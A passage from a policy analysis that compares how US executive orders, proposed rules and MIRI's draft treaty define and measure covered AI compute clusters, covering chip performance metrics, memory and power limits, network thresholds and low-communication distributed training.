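A larger gap is that the draft defines the cluster but not the facility. Article II has no entry for "facility", and Article V only sets requirements for declared facilities. Inspectors must be able to enter them, which includes, for example, being able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. A state also may not spread its chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. These rules don't define the boundary between one declared facility and the next. The CWC's concept of a plant site could fill the gap. The cluster definition would then determine which chips a state must declare, and the site definition would determine what an inspector visits.

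States would have 120 days to submit a register of their clusters and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, the links between them, and serial numbers where available, far more than the three items in the 2023 order. Because the register includes the links, inspectors could regroup the chips under a different definition without asking for new data.

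Unlike the American texts, MIRI's draft bars states from breaking up, concealing or reassigning chips so that a covered cluster stops being one, and from rotating small stocks between sites to defeat monitoring. The procedure for changing the threshold also differs. Under the 2023 order, the Commerce Secretary could revise the definition after consulting other departments. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the cluster size at once in an emergency, but the change would end after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

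### Requiring every test or any one

The order and the MIRI draft both require a minimum capacity, but they use different rules to decide which chips count toward it.

Order: same data center AND linked at over 100 Gbit/s AND 10^20 operations per second

MIRI draft: over 16 H100-equivalents AND (same place OR over 25 Gbit/s OR working together)

Under the order, an operator avoids coverage by failing any one test. Under the MIRI draft, it has to fail all three tests for adding chips up, which means keeping the chips apart, keeping the total bandwidth low and never using them on one job. The agreement is meant to prevent operators from training one model on the combined chips, and an operator that does all of this has given up the ability to do so. The test of whether chips work together is the hardest to verify. Inspectors can see a building and measure a cable, but they need evidence of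 how the operator used the chips to know whether two distant groups worked on one job.

The table applies three of the definitions to some cases. It assumes that the machines inside each building have fast links unless stated otherwise. For the MIRI draft, it uses the evidently intended meaning.

| Case | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 H100s in one building | Covered | Covered | Covered |
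| 60,000 in each of two neighboring buildings, 200 Gbit/s between them | Covered if the campus is one "datacenter" | Not covered | Covered |
| 60,000 in each of two cities, 400 Gbit/s between them | Not covered | Covered if the line is "data center networking" | Covered |
| 24 in one building with no network | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 12 in each of two cities, training one model over a 1 Gbit/s line | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
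| 12 in each of two cities, doing separate work over a 1 Gbit/s line | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The MIRI draft gives a clear answer in the cases with 60,000 chips per building, mainly because its threshold is so low. Each building is thousands of times over it, so it hardly matters whether the two buildings count as one cluster or two. The rule for adding up chips affects only groups of about 16 chips. The 10^20 threshold is about 6,300 times higher, and at that level the same kind of rule determines whether the largest companies report anything.

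Because any one link is enough, the definition also covers groups of chips that nobody would call a cluster. If three unrelated firms each keep one eight-chip server in the same rented hall, their 24 co-located chips form a covered cluster that none of the firms owns. The definition has no test of ownership or control, and neither do the American ones, which name the responsible party in a separate clause. The CWC, by contrast, includes "one operational control" in its definition of a plant site.

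Each choice suits its purpose reasonably well. The order asked companies under US jurisdiction for information, and the government could revise the definition if it missed an unusual arrangement. In 2023, requiring a cluster to meet every test also gave a fair description of a machine for training a leading model, and it excluded nearly all other machines. MIRI's draft bans covered clusters outside declared facilities, and it is meant for rival states that would have strong reasons to look for gaps. Requiring every test seems to be a mistake in such an agreement.

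None of these texts combines a high threshold with a rule that any one link is enough. Such a definition would cover both split 120,000-chip arrangements without covering small owners. It would also count the chips of unrelated tenants on a very large shared campus together, so it would need a test of control or an exception for those tenants.

### Limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and tabulate their thresholds. Four specify none, because they deal with verification methods and leave the numbers to negotiators. Of the other four, the one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) limits only the total computing in a training run, to 10^25 operations. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025), Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and MIRI's draft also limit the rate of computing.

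Miotti and colleagues would require a license for capacity above 10^17 operations per second, about 100 H100s, and ban capacity above 10^19. Aguirre's thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^18 and 10^20, so his ban begins where the 2023 order's reporting requirement began. In both proposals the ban threshold is 100 times the licensing threshold, whereas the CWC's inspection threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals is ten times its declaration threshold.

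Dividing a proposal's limit on total computing by its limit on rate gives the time the largest permitted facility would need, running at peak, to reach the limit on the total. For Aguirre this is 10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. That facility could train a forbidden model within a year even at 40% of peak, so inspectors would have to watch closely what it ran. For Miotti and colleagues the time is 10^8 seconds, a little over three years. Their rate limit would therefore do much to enforce the limit on the total, but it would also forbid facilities a tenth the size of the largest that Aguirre allows. In MIRI's draft, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned total, but only about a week to reach the level at which monitoring starts.

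Koopmanschap and Barten list only the numbers for Miotti and colleagues and for Aguirre, without any rule for adding up machines. The last column of the table below gives the time a cluster running at peak speed would take to reach each text's limit on training, which is 10^26 operations in the American texts.

| Text | Capacity limit, operations per second | About how many H100s | Which machines to add up | Time to reach the training limit |
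|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10^20 | 101,000 | Same data center and over 100 Gbit/s | 12 days |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^20 | 101,000 | Over 100 Gbit/s | 12 days |
| 2024 proposed rule (never final) | Over 10^20 | 101,000 | Over 300 Gbit/s | 12 days |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Over 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | Same place, or over 25 Gbit/s in total, or working together | 2 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10^17 (license), 10^19 (ban) | 101 and 10,100 | No rule listed | 3.2 years at both levels |
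| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^18 (license), 10^20 (ban) | 1,010 and 101,000 | No rule listed | 116 days at both levels |

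## Measuring a cluster's capacity

The American texts set their threshold at 10^20 operations per second, and MIRI's draft sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents. To compare a cluster with either figure, an operator or inspector has to calculate its capacity, and the result depends on choices that most of the texts leave open.

### Adding up the chips

A cluster's peak capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the most operations per second that one chip can do. If the cluster has several types of chip, its peak capacity is the sum of the results for each type. A white paper from Kinara, a company that sells AI chips, explains that manufacturers calculate the rate for one chip from its design, by multiplying the number of calculations it can do at once by its highest clock speed.

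A company might own 50,000 H100s and 15,000 of the newer Rubin chips. Each Rubin chip can do 4 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to NVIDIA.

(50,000 × 9.9 × 10^14) + (15,000 × 4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second

This cluster passes the American threshold, although neither group of chips would pass it alone.

Calculating a cluster's capacity requires knowing the exact version of each chip. The H100 comes in SXM and PCIe versions, and the table in the University of Tübingen's *H100* shows that the PCIe version is about three quarters as fast. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes 101,000 SXM chips or 132,000 PCIe chips.

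The number of chips in a cluster depends on whether each package or each processor die counts as a chip. Lockwood's notes on AI hardware record two names for one Rubin rack, NVL144 and NVL72. The larger number counts the two dies in each package separately. Both counts give the same capacity when multiplied by the matching rate, per die or per package, but a treaty that sets a threshold of "10,000 chips" would need to define "chip".

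### Precision and sparsity

A chip runs faster on shorter numbers. At 8 bits, the H100's rate doubles to about 1,980 trillion operations a second, so the number of H100s needed to reach 10^20 operations a second falls from 101,000 to about 50,500. Neither the 2023 executive order nor the 2024 proposed rule specifies a number of bits.

Sparsity, which lets a chip skip zeros, can double the figure again. Qualcomm (2025), another chipmaker, publishes only dense ratings, which leave out this gain, because it considers them more realistic. Other companies advertise the higher figure. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet gives the 16-bit rate as 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk for sparsity. The H100 product page lists "one petaflop" (1,000 trillion operations per second) in a 32-bit format called TF32. The datasheet has an asterisk beside that figure too, so someone who copied it from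 the product page would report twice the dense rate.

The 2024 proposed rule settled how to treat sparsity and multiply-accumulates, but precision now matters more than either, because newer chips gain most of their speed at low precision. The table includes figures for the H100, Rubin, and Blackwell, the generation between them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Rubin's 4-bit training rate is 3.5 times Blackwell's, which makes Blackwell's about 10^16.

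| Chip | Counting convention | Operations per second, one chip | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 bits, multiply-accumulate counted once | 4.95 × 10^14 | 202,000 |
| H100 | 16 bits | 9.9 × 10^14 | 101,000 |
| H100 | 8 bits | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| H100 | 8 bits, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,300 |
| Blackwell | 4 bits | 10^16 | 10,000 |
| Rubin | 16 bits | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |
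| Rubin | 8 bits | 1.75 × 10^16 | 5,700 |
| Rubin | 4 bits | 3.5 × 10^16 | 2,900 |
| Rubin | 4 bits, with sparsity | 5 × 10^16 | 2,000 |

The American texts refer to a cluster's "theoretical maximum" for training AI. Read strictly, that means the highest rate at which the chip can train. For Rubin, this would be the 4-bit rate, since NVIDIA lists 4 bits as a training format. At that rate, 40 racks of 72 chips would reach the threshold. That is only five SuperPODs, the standard eight-rack blocks that Lockwood describes. The White House probably did not have such a small cluster in mind in 2023, when the leading chip was the H100.

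The number format used to measure a cluster's capacity can determine whether it exceeds the threshold. For example, NVIDIA is working with Noetra on a national AI system for Japan with 27,500 Rubin chips. Its peak capacity would be 9.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 4 bits and 1.1 × 10^20 at 16 bits, both above the threshold, but 5.5 × 10^19 in the TF32 format, which is below it.

### Total processing performance

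US export controls deal with precision by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula for total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and the 2 follows the industry's way of counting them. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. For a chip that also has a sparse rating, the formula uses the dense one. The H100 gets the same result at two precisions:

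16 bits: 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

8 bits: 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840

With TPP, an operator can no longer halve or double a cluster's measured capacity by choosing between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. TPP still depends somewhat on precision, because not every chip doubles its speed when the numbers are half as long. Rubin's TPP is 140,000 at 4 and 8 bits, but only 64,000 at 16 bits. The export rule uses the highest value.

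Converting a threshold of 10^20 operations per second to TPP requires a bit length. At 16 bits, the threshold equals a TPP of 1.6 billion, which 101,000 H100s or 11,400 Rubin chips would reach. At 8 bits, the TPP would be half as large.

An H100-equivalent is a TPP of 15,840, so a cluster's size in H100-equivalents is the sum of its chips' TPPs divided by 15,840. If Anyone Builds It also defines the unit as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The two definitions agree for the H100 but not for Rubin:

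By TPP: 140,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 8.8 H100-equivalents

By 16-bit speed: 4,000 ÷ 990 ≈ 4.0 H100-equivalents

MIRI's limit of 16 would therefore allow an owner one unregistered Rubin chip under the first definition and three under the second. The website says the limit uses the sum of the chips' TPPs, which supports the first definition. But its version of the formula leaves out the instruction to take the highest value. Unless a sentence is added to include it, an owner could calculate TPP at 16 bits and keep three chips.

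NVIDIA projects that Rubin can train a very large model of a particular type with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell. This fits the TPP comparison fairly well, since Rubin's TPP is 3.5 times Blackwell's. It is weak evidence, though, because the projection comes from the seller and also reflects better memory and networking.

One argument against TPP is that it understates what chips can do with short numbers. It counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, although models lose little when developers use shorter numbers. If a model trains almost as well at 8 bits as at 16, an H100 does the work about twice as fast at 8 bits, but its TPP is the same. *If Anyone Builds It* partly allows for this by counting training compute as either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. As a result, the limit on clusters and the limit on training runs use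 different units. One unregistered Rubin chip at its 4-bit peak could perform 10^24 operations, the total that MIRI's draft bans, in about 11 months, while 16 H100s at 16 bits would take two years.

A treaty must also specify which processors to count. The export rule covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 (about 0.3 H100-equivalents) and some chips below that threshold with high performance per square millimeter. It exempts chips below the threshold that were not designed or marketed for data centers. This works for trade in individual chips, but a treaty with the same exemption could miss a large cluster of gaming cards. *If Anyone Builds It* instead includes any hardware that can be "effectively repurposed" for AI, and leaves the precise list to an annex.

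### Peak and sustained performance

No cluster works at its peak for long, because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and some fail. A rating in operations per second is calculated as if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Kinara warns that real performance can be much lower, though its white paper promotes a chip that it says does better than its rating suggests. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *How to Evaluate Deep Neural Network Processors*, caution against comparing chips by operations per second per watt alone, since designs also differ in how much memory they have and how it connects to the arithmetic units.

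Sustained performance determines how long a training run takes, but a threshold based on it has the same weakness as a CWC-style test run, because the result depends on software that the operator controls. At 40% of peak, the company with 120,000 H100s sustains less than 5 × 10^19, so it would have nothing to declare. If its engineers later raised that share to 85%, the same chips would cross the threshold without inspectors seeing any change.

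An inspector can establish a cluster's peak performance just by counting the chips, confirming their type and looking up the rating. The rating is the weak point, because the export formula accepts the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, and published figures can change. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported a memory speed of 22 terabytes per second for NVIDIA's Rubin chip, but NVIDIA's specifications now give 19.2.

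The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent laboratory to confirm the TPP, memory and connection speeds of certain chips before they can go to China. The laboratory chooses a sample from each batch and must have no financial stake in the sale. The exporter must also explain any change in the specifications since the model first shipped. A treaty body could run similar tests on each new type of chip and publish an official rating, so that inspectors at a site would only have to identify and count the chips.

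A test measures a chip as its maker or owner has configured it, but software may be able to restore speed that they have disabled. The treaty should therefore base a chip's rating on what its hardware can do with every feature on.

Inspectors could still use sustained performance to check what an operator reports about past work. Suppose a company says it trained a model for 90 days on 100,000 H100s, using 10^26 operations.

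Most the cluster could have done: 9.9 × 10^19 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^26 operations

Share used: 10^26 ÷ (7.7 × 10^26) ≈ 13%

That is low enough to justify asking what else the chips were doing. A result above 100% would be possible only if the company had used lower precision than the peak figure assumes.

### Memory

Two clusters with the same TPP can differ in what they can train, because chips carry different amounts of memory. A model's parameters, the numbers it learns, must fit in the memory of the chips training it. A trillion parameters at 16 bits take up 2,000 gigabytes (GB), and training needs much more for its working data. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, which is too little even for the parameters. The H200 has almost the same TPP as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, so sixteen of them have 2,256 GB, enough to hold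 the parameters.

This matters most under a low threshold, where someone might try to train a model on many small groups of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an evader who secretly collects thousands of chips, splits them into groups (or "nodes") of just under 16 H100-equivalents each, and trains one model across the nodes over the internet. MIRI's definition already covered such a network. But if inspectors found one node, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

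In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a second limit. A set of chips now also counts as a covered cluster if it has more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The table shows the largest group of each type of chip that would stay within both limits. It uses TPP to calculate H100-equivalents.

| Chip | TPP | Memory per chip | Most chips within 16 H100-equivalents | Most chips within 1,280 GB | Most chips within both |
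|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 256 GB | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 288 GB | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The new limit affects chips with a lot of memory for their speed, such as the MI325X. It makes no difference for Rubin, because two Rubin chips already exceed the limit on arithmetic.

MIRI says the change nearly doubles an evader's cost and requires five times as many nodes. Both figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried, and the post that gives them summarizes a forthcoming report. For the chips in the table, the memory limit shrinks the largest node by a factor of 2.4 at most, so the fivefold figure must depend on other chips or a different network arrangement.

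The number of nodes probably matters more than the cost. A government determined to cheat could pay twice as much, but MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of nodes, each with technicians to install and maintain it. Every extra site is another chance for a whistleblower to report the network or for a foreign intelligence agency to find it.

The January 2026 export rule also considers both arithmetic and memory, but it limits memory speed instead of memory size. A chip qualifies for the more lenient review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 GB per second. Memory speed affects how close a chip can get to its peak, so this limit gives some indication of sustained performance without a benchmark run. Memory size is the better test for MIRI's purpose, because it determines how large a model one node can hold.

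A memory test adds less to an agreement with a threshold near 10^20. The 101,000 H100s that reach the threshold have about 8 million GB of memory in total, and the 25,000 Rubin chips that reach it at 16 bits have about 7 million GB. A memory limit of that size would cover roughly the same clusters as the threshold.

### Electrical power

An inspector who cannot count the chips could measure the cluster's electricity use instead. Koopmanschap and Barten use a conversion that works out at 1 kilowatt per H100. The chip uses up to 700 watts, according to the NVIDIA datasheet, and the other server components, the network and the cooling use the rest. Electricity use is hard to hide in paperwork because a large site needs a grid connection or its own generators. Satellites can also find large sites by their cooling equipment.

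A US executive order of July 2025 already uses power to define a large AI site (Federal Register, 2025). It defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs over 100 megawatts (MW) of "new load dedicated to" AI work, such as training models, running them or producing synthetic data. That is enough power for roughly 100,000 H100s, almost the same as the 2023 order's threshold.

The two orders have very different purposes, however. The 2025 order is meant to speed up construction by easing federal regulation, so a company gains by qualifying and has no reason to understate its power demand. Under a treaty, the same company would gain by staying below the threshold. The order's wording would also cause problems in a treaty. "New load" leaves out a site that upgrades its chips but keeps its existing power supply, and an operator could argue that a site isn't "dedicated to" AI because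 it also does other work.

Power alone does not show what a site is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. Smelters and paper mills also use large, steady amounts of power. A treaty that relied only on power would require states to declare many sites with no AI chips.

The ratio of computing to power also changes with each generation of chips. NVIDIA says that, in a configuration it designed, a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kW per chip.

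| Within 100 MW | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | 100,000 | 162,000 |
| H100-equivalents by TPP | 100,000 | 354,000 |
| Power needed for 10^20 at 16 bits | 101 MW | 63 MW |

Real sites need somewhat more power per H100 than this, so the true gain is a little larger.

As chips improve, a site just under a fixed limit of 100 MW can do more and more computing without a declaration, while a fixed limit of 10^20 operations per second covers smaller and smaller sites. Power is probably best used to check declarations. If a site declares 10,000 H100s but draws 30 MW, more than those chips should need, inspectors have a good reason to visit. Under the January 2026 export rule, exporters report each chip's peak power consumption at its highest TPP, and a treaty body could use the same figure to work out how much power a declared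 set of chips should draw.

### Updating the threshold

Governments have had to revise limits on computer performance before. In 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), now the Bureau of Industry and Security, raised the limit for exporting general-purpose processors under a license exception from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). One H100 chip does roughly 80,000 times as many operations per second as the 2002 limit allowed, although the old formula counted operations somewhat differently.

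Four years later the US government had to replace the formula itself. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure had not kept up with changes in computer design. It gave similar ratings to systems built from cheap, widely available processors and to the specialized machines that worried the government. The new formula counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suited the scientific computers of the time. By that measure Rubin is no faster than an H100, since both do about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second on their ordinary arithmetic units. An AI treaty with a permanently fixed formula could have a similar problem the next time chip designs change.

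The parties would also have to agree on whether to raise or lower the threshold over time. Under the 2024 proposed rule in the Federal Register, the Commerce Secretary's updates were expected to limit how many more companies would have to report, which implies a rising threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten argue for a falling one, since dangerous capabilities may come to need less computing. If better training methods halved the computing needed every year, a threshold of 10^20 would have to drop to about 1.3 × 10^19 after three years to cover the same models, and 3,100 Rubin chips would reach that at 16 bits. For a treaty about dangerous models, Koopmanschap and Barten's argument seems stronger. But the number of covered sites would grow quickly as hardware got cheaper and better methods lowered the threshold.

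Drafters could write the changes into the text in advance, as the 2025 export rule does. The rule presumes that chips from advanced factories are restricted. One way for a factory to overcome the presumption is to attest that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the chip has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. A schedule lets companies plan and needs no further vote, but it relies on a forecast and can contain mistakes. Read literally, the rule's schedule provides no limit above 30 billion for 2028.

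The alternative is regular review by the treaty body. MIRI's draft gives this job to its institutions. A note on If Anyone Builds It says that 16 H100s is already twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe. If the United States and China each have a veto, as they would on MIRI's council, either could keep the old threshold in place. A treaty could instead lower the threshold by a fixed percentage each year unless the members vote to keep it.

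The parties could also set the threshold as a share of the world's AI computing capacity, such as 0.1%, so that it keeps pace with hardware automatically. But a company could not tell whether it had to declare a cluster without knowing how many chips everyone else had, and a state that hid chips would lower the estimated total and therefore the threshold for all the others.

Whichever method the parties choose, they will find it easier to change the number if declarations list the type and quantity of chips, as MIRI's register would, instead of a single capacity figure.

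## The interconnect test

Adding up peak capacity makes sense only for chips that could work on the same model. A hundred thousand H100s in unrelated servers have the same peak capacity as a hundred thousand in one training cluster, but they are networked differently. The three American texts therefore require a fast link between chips, and the MIRI draft treats such a link as sufficient.

### Why training needs a fast network

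Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it at once, each on a different share of the data. At every step, each copy computes a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry for each of the model's parameters. The copies average their gradients and apply the result, so they all start the next step with identical parameters. In large setups, thousands of chips share gradients across the entire network this way, according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*.

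A large model also doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy is split across several. These chips exchange intermediate results many times within each step, which requires even faster links.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long the gradient exchange would take over home internet connections, which typically upload at about 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s), or 0.06 Gbit/s. Its example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and about 235,000 updates in its training run. Each copy sends and receives one 32-bit number per parameter:

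2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

The whole run would take about 5,000 years. The table shows the same calculation for the speeds in the draft definitions and for a modern AI server.

| Link from each copy of the model | Exchange time per update | Exchange time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 Gbit/s (home upload) | 8 days | 5,000 years |
| 25 Gbit/s | 29 minutes | 13 years |
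| 100 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | 3.2 years |
| 300 Gbit/s | 2.4 minutes | 1.1 years |
| 3,200 Gbit/s (server with eight H100s) | 13 seconds | 36 days |

Engineers can shorten these times by using 16-bit gradients or by spreading each copy of the model over many servers that each have their own link. Still, given the times in the table, a drafter in 2023 could reasonably have used a link speed of around 100 Gbit/s to identify training machines.

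### The networks inside a data center

The scale-up network joins the chips inside a server or rack. In an H100 server this is NVIDIA's NVLink, which runs at 900 gigabytes per second according to Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips. That figure is per chip and counts both directions, so an H100 can send 3,600 Gbit/s to its neighbors while receiving at the same rate. The scale-out network joins servers and racks to one another. An H100 server typically has eight 400 Gbit/s adapters for this, one per chip.

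| Speed in each direction, Gbit/s | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up, per chip | 3,600 | 14,400 |
| Scale-out, per chip | 400 | 1,600 |
| Scale-out, per host | 3,200 (8 chips) | 6,400 (4 chips) |

A host is a single computer with its own main processor. In a Rubin rack, NVLink joins 18 hosts, so the scale-up network is no longer confined to one host. The American texts refer to "data center networking" but don't make clear whether such a link counts.

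Engineers arrange the scale-out network in a few standard patterns. In a fat tree, servers connect to switches, which connect to higher layers of switches. The upper layers have as much total capacity as the lower ones, so any half of the machines can exchange data with the other half at full speed. A rail-optimized network is a variant in which the first chip of every server connects to one switch, the second chip to another, and so on. It suits training because chips in the same position exchange the most data. Google's AI chips use a torus, in which each chip connects directly to its neighbors (six in three dimensions) and chips at one edge connect to those at the opposite edge.

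### How one cable merges two clusters

Under the 2024 proposed rule, machines belong together if they are "transitively connected" by networking of over 300 Gbit/s. Suppose an operator has two halls, each with 60,000 H100s in 7,500 servers on a 400 Gbit/s network, and then runs a single cable between them:

7,500 servers in hall A ↔ switches in A ↔ **one 400 Gbit/s cable** ↔ switches in B ↔ 7,500 servers in hall B

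Without the cable, A and B are separate clusters of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second each, both under the threshold. With the cable, a chain of fast links connects every server in A to every server in B, so they count as one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20, which the operator must report.

Yet when the 60,000 chips in one hall share the cable, each gets only about 7 Mbit/s, roughly a ninth of a home connection's upload speed. The transitive test checks whether a path exists, regardless of its capacity relative to the machines that use it.

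Bisection bandwidth measures that capacity. To find it, an engineer divides the machines into equal halves, choosing the split that cuts the least network capacity, and adds up the capacity of the cut links. The result is 60,000 × 400 = 24 million Gbit/s for 120,000 H100s on one full-speed fat tree, and 400 Gbit/s for the two joined halls.

### What "over 100 Gbit/s" measures

The speed threshold in the 2023 order and in the proposed rule in the Federal Register could apply to one port, to all the ports on a host or to the whole network, and the choice can decide whether a cluster is covered. For example, a company might build a cluster of 110,000 H100s, with a peak of 1.09 × 10^20 operations per second, to answer customers' queries. To save money on the network, it might give each of its 13,750 servers only two 100 Gbit/s ports.

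| Reading | This cluster, Gbit/s | Over 25? | Over 100? | Over 300? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One port | 100 | Yes | No | No |
| One host | 200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| All hosts added together | 2,750,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company would owe a report under the order on two of the three readings, and under the proposed rule on only one.

The port reading seems closest to what the American drafters had in mind. Network ports come in standard speeds, including 25, 100, 200 and 400 Gbit/s. A cutoff of "over 100" excludes the common 100 Gbit/s port, and a cutoff of 300 falls between 200 and 400. But this reading is also the easiest to evade. A 400 Gbit/s port usually consists of four 100 Gbit/s lanes, and an operator can use a splitter cable to turn it into four separate ports. None of these exceeds 100 Gbit/s, and the server loses no bandwidth.

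If the 300 Gbit/s figure is read as a total for the whole network, almost any large cluster would meet it. The 12,600 servers that hold 101,000 H100s would together exceed it even if each had only a home internet connection.

MIRI's draft agreement adds up the bandwidth between hosts and sets the threshold at 25 Gbit/s. MIRI chose that figure because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, so that ordinary people would never break the agreement by accident. But the sum grows with the number of hosts, and about 420 home computers uploading at 60 Mbit/s together reach 25 Gbit/s.

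A port speed of 25 Gbit/s is normal for an ordinary cloud server. A cutoff of 100 Gbit/s separated most ordinary servers from AI servers in 2023, but it is no longer reliable because many data centers now install faster ports for storage and general traffic. A cutoff of 300 Gbit/s per port still separates them fairly well. All three speeds are far above what the latest training methods need between sites.

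### Training with little communication

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a training method called DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"). Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their parameters and apply the result, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500.

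Later versions reduce it further. Some split the model into fragments and send them in turn, so the link carries a small, steady flow instead of occasional bursts. Others use fewer bits per number, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) describes a training method that does not require sites to keep pace with one another. It splits the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step through a central synchronizer, which does not wait for slow or broken sites. The team used the method with eight groups of chips to train models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and compared them with conventionally trained ones. At 5 billion parameters, average scores on text benchmarks were 69.8 with the new method and 70.1 with conventional training.

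*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) simulated training across eight data centers and found that its method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training. The paper also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

These are small models by current standards, and the results come from the method's developers. The paper also cites a contrary result from 2025, in which Acker and colleagues found that their version of DiLoCo did worse than conventional training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues argue that the method compares better as models grow, but their evidence covers models only up to 9 billion parameters.

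In another experiment, the team started with four groups of chips and repeatedly added as many as twelve more groups for part of the run, imitating spare capacity that comes and goes between day and night. This cut the training time by 38% without lowering the scores. The result matters to inspectors because it means a data center could belong to a training cluster for a few hours at a time.

Companies and volunteers have run larger models over the public internet:

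| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Machines | Reported link speed, Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers, 8 H100s each | Internet links, speed varied |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 servers, 8 B200s each | 0.11 up, 0.5 down |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single A100s | 0.86 up, 1.3 down |

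(Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

Covenant-72B is the largest of these to produce a finished model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with suitable hardware could join and that at least 70 participants did. Each alternated between 20 minutes of training, about 30 steps, and an average of 70 seconds exchanging data, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized LLaMA-2-70B, but it trailed on several other tests. LLaMA-2 was released in 2023 and belongs to a much older generation of models.

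The reported speeds look wrong, however. The method sends one change in every 64, at 14 bits each:

72 billion ÷ 64 × 14 bits ≈ 2 gigabytes per participant per round

Each participant must download about 37 gigabytes in total from up to 19 others. At 0.5 Gbit/s, that takes ten minutes, not the reported 70 seconds. The times would fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times higher, at 0.9 Gbit/s up and 4 Gbit/s down. In either case, each participant's link was well under 25 Gbit/s.

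In Covenant-72B, every participant needed enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a run that avoided this by splitting the model into 16 stages and giving each chip one stage. The chips were in five US data centers and had to pass intermediate results from stage to stage at every step. This normally requires very fast links, so the developers compressed the results by a factor of 64. The run reached about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place.

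Orion-100B was a test of whether the system works, and its developers stopped it after about two days. At the 9,000 tokens per second they report, processing a trillion tokens would take three and a half years. But by TPP, its 48 chips add up to only about 15 H100-equivalents, just under MIRI's limit of 16, although their combined memory is well over the limit MIRI added in 2026. Pluralis, which also develops such methods, has trained a smaller model, with 7.5 billion parameters, on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips.

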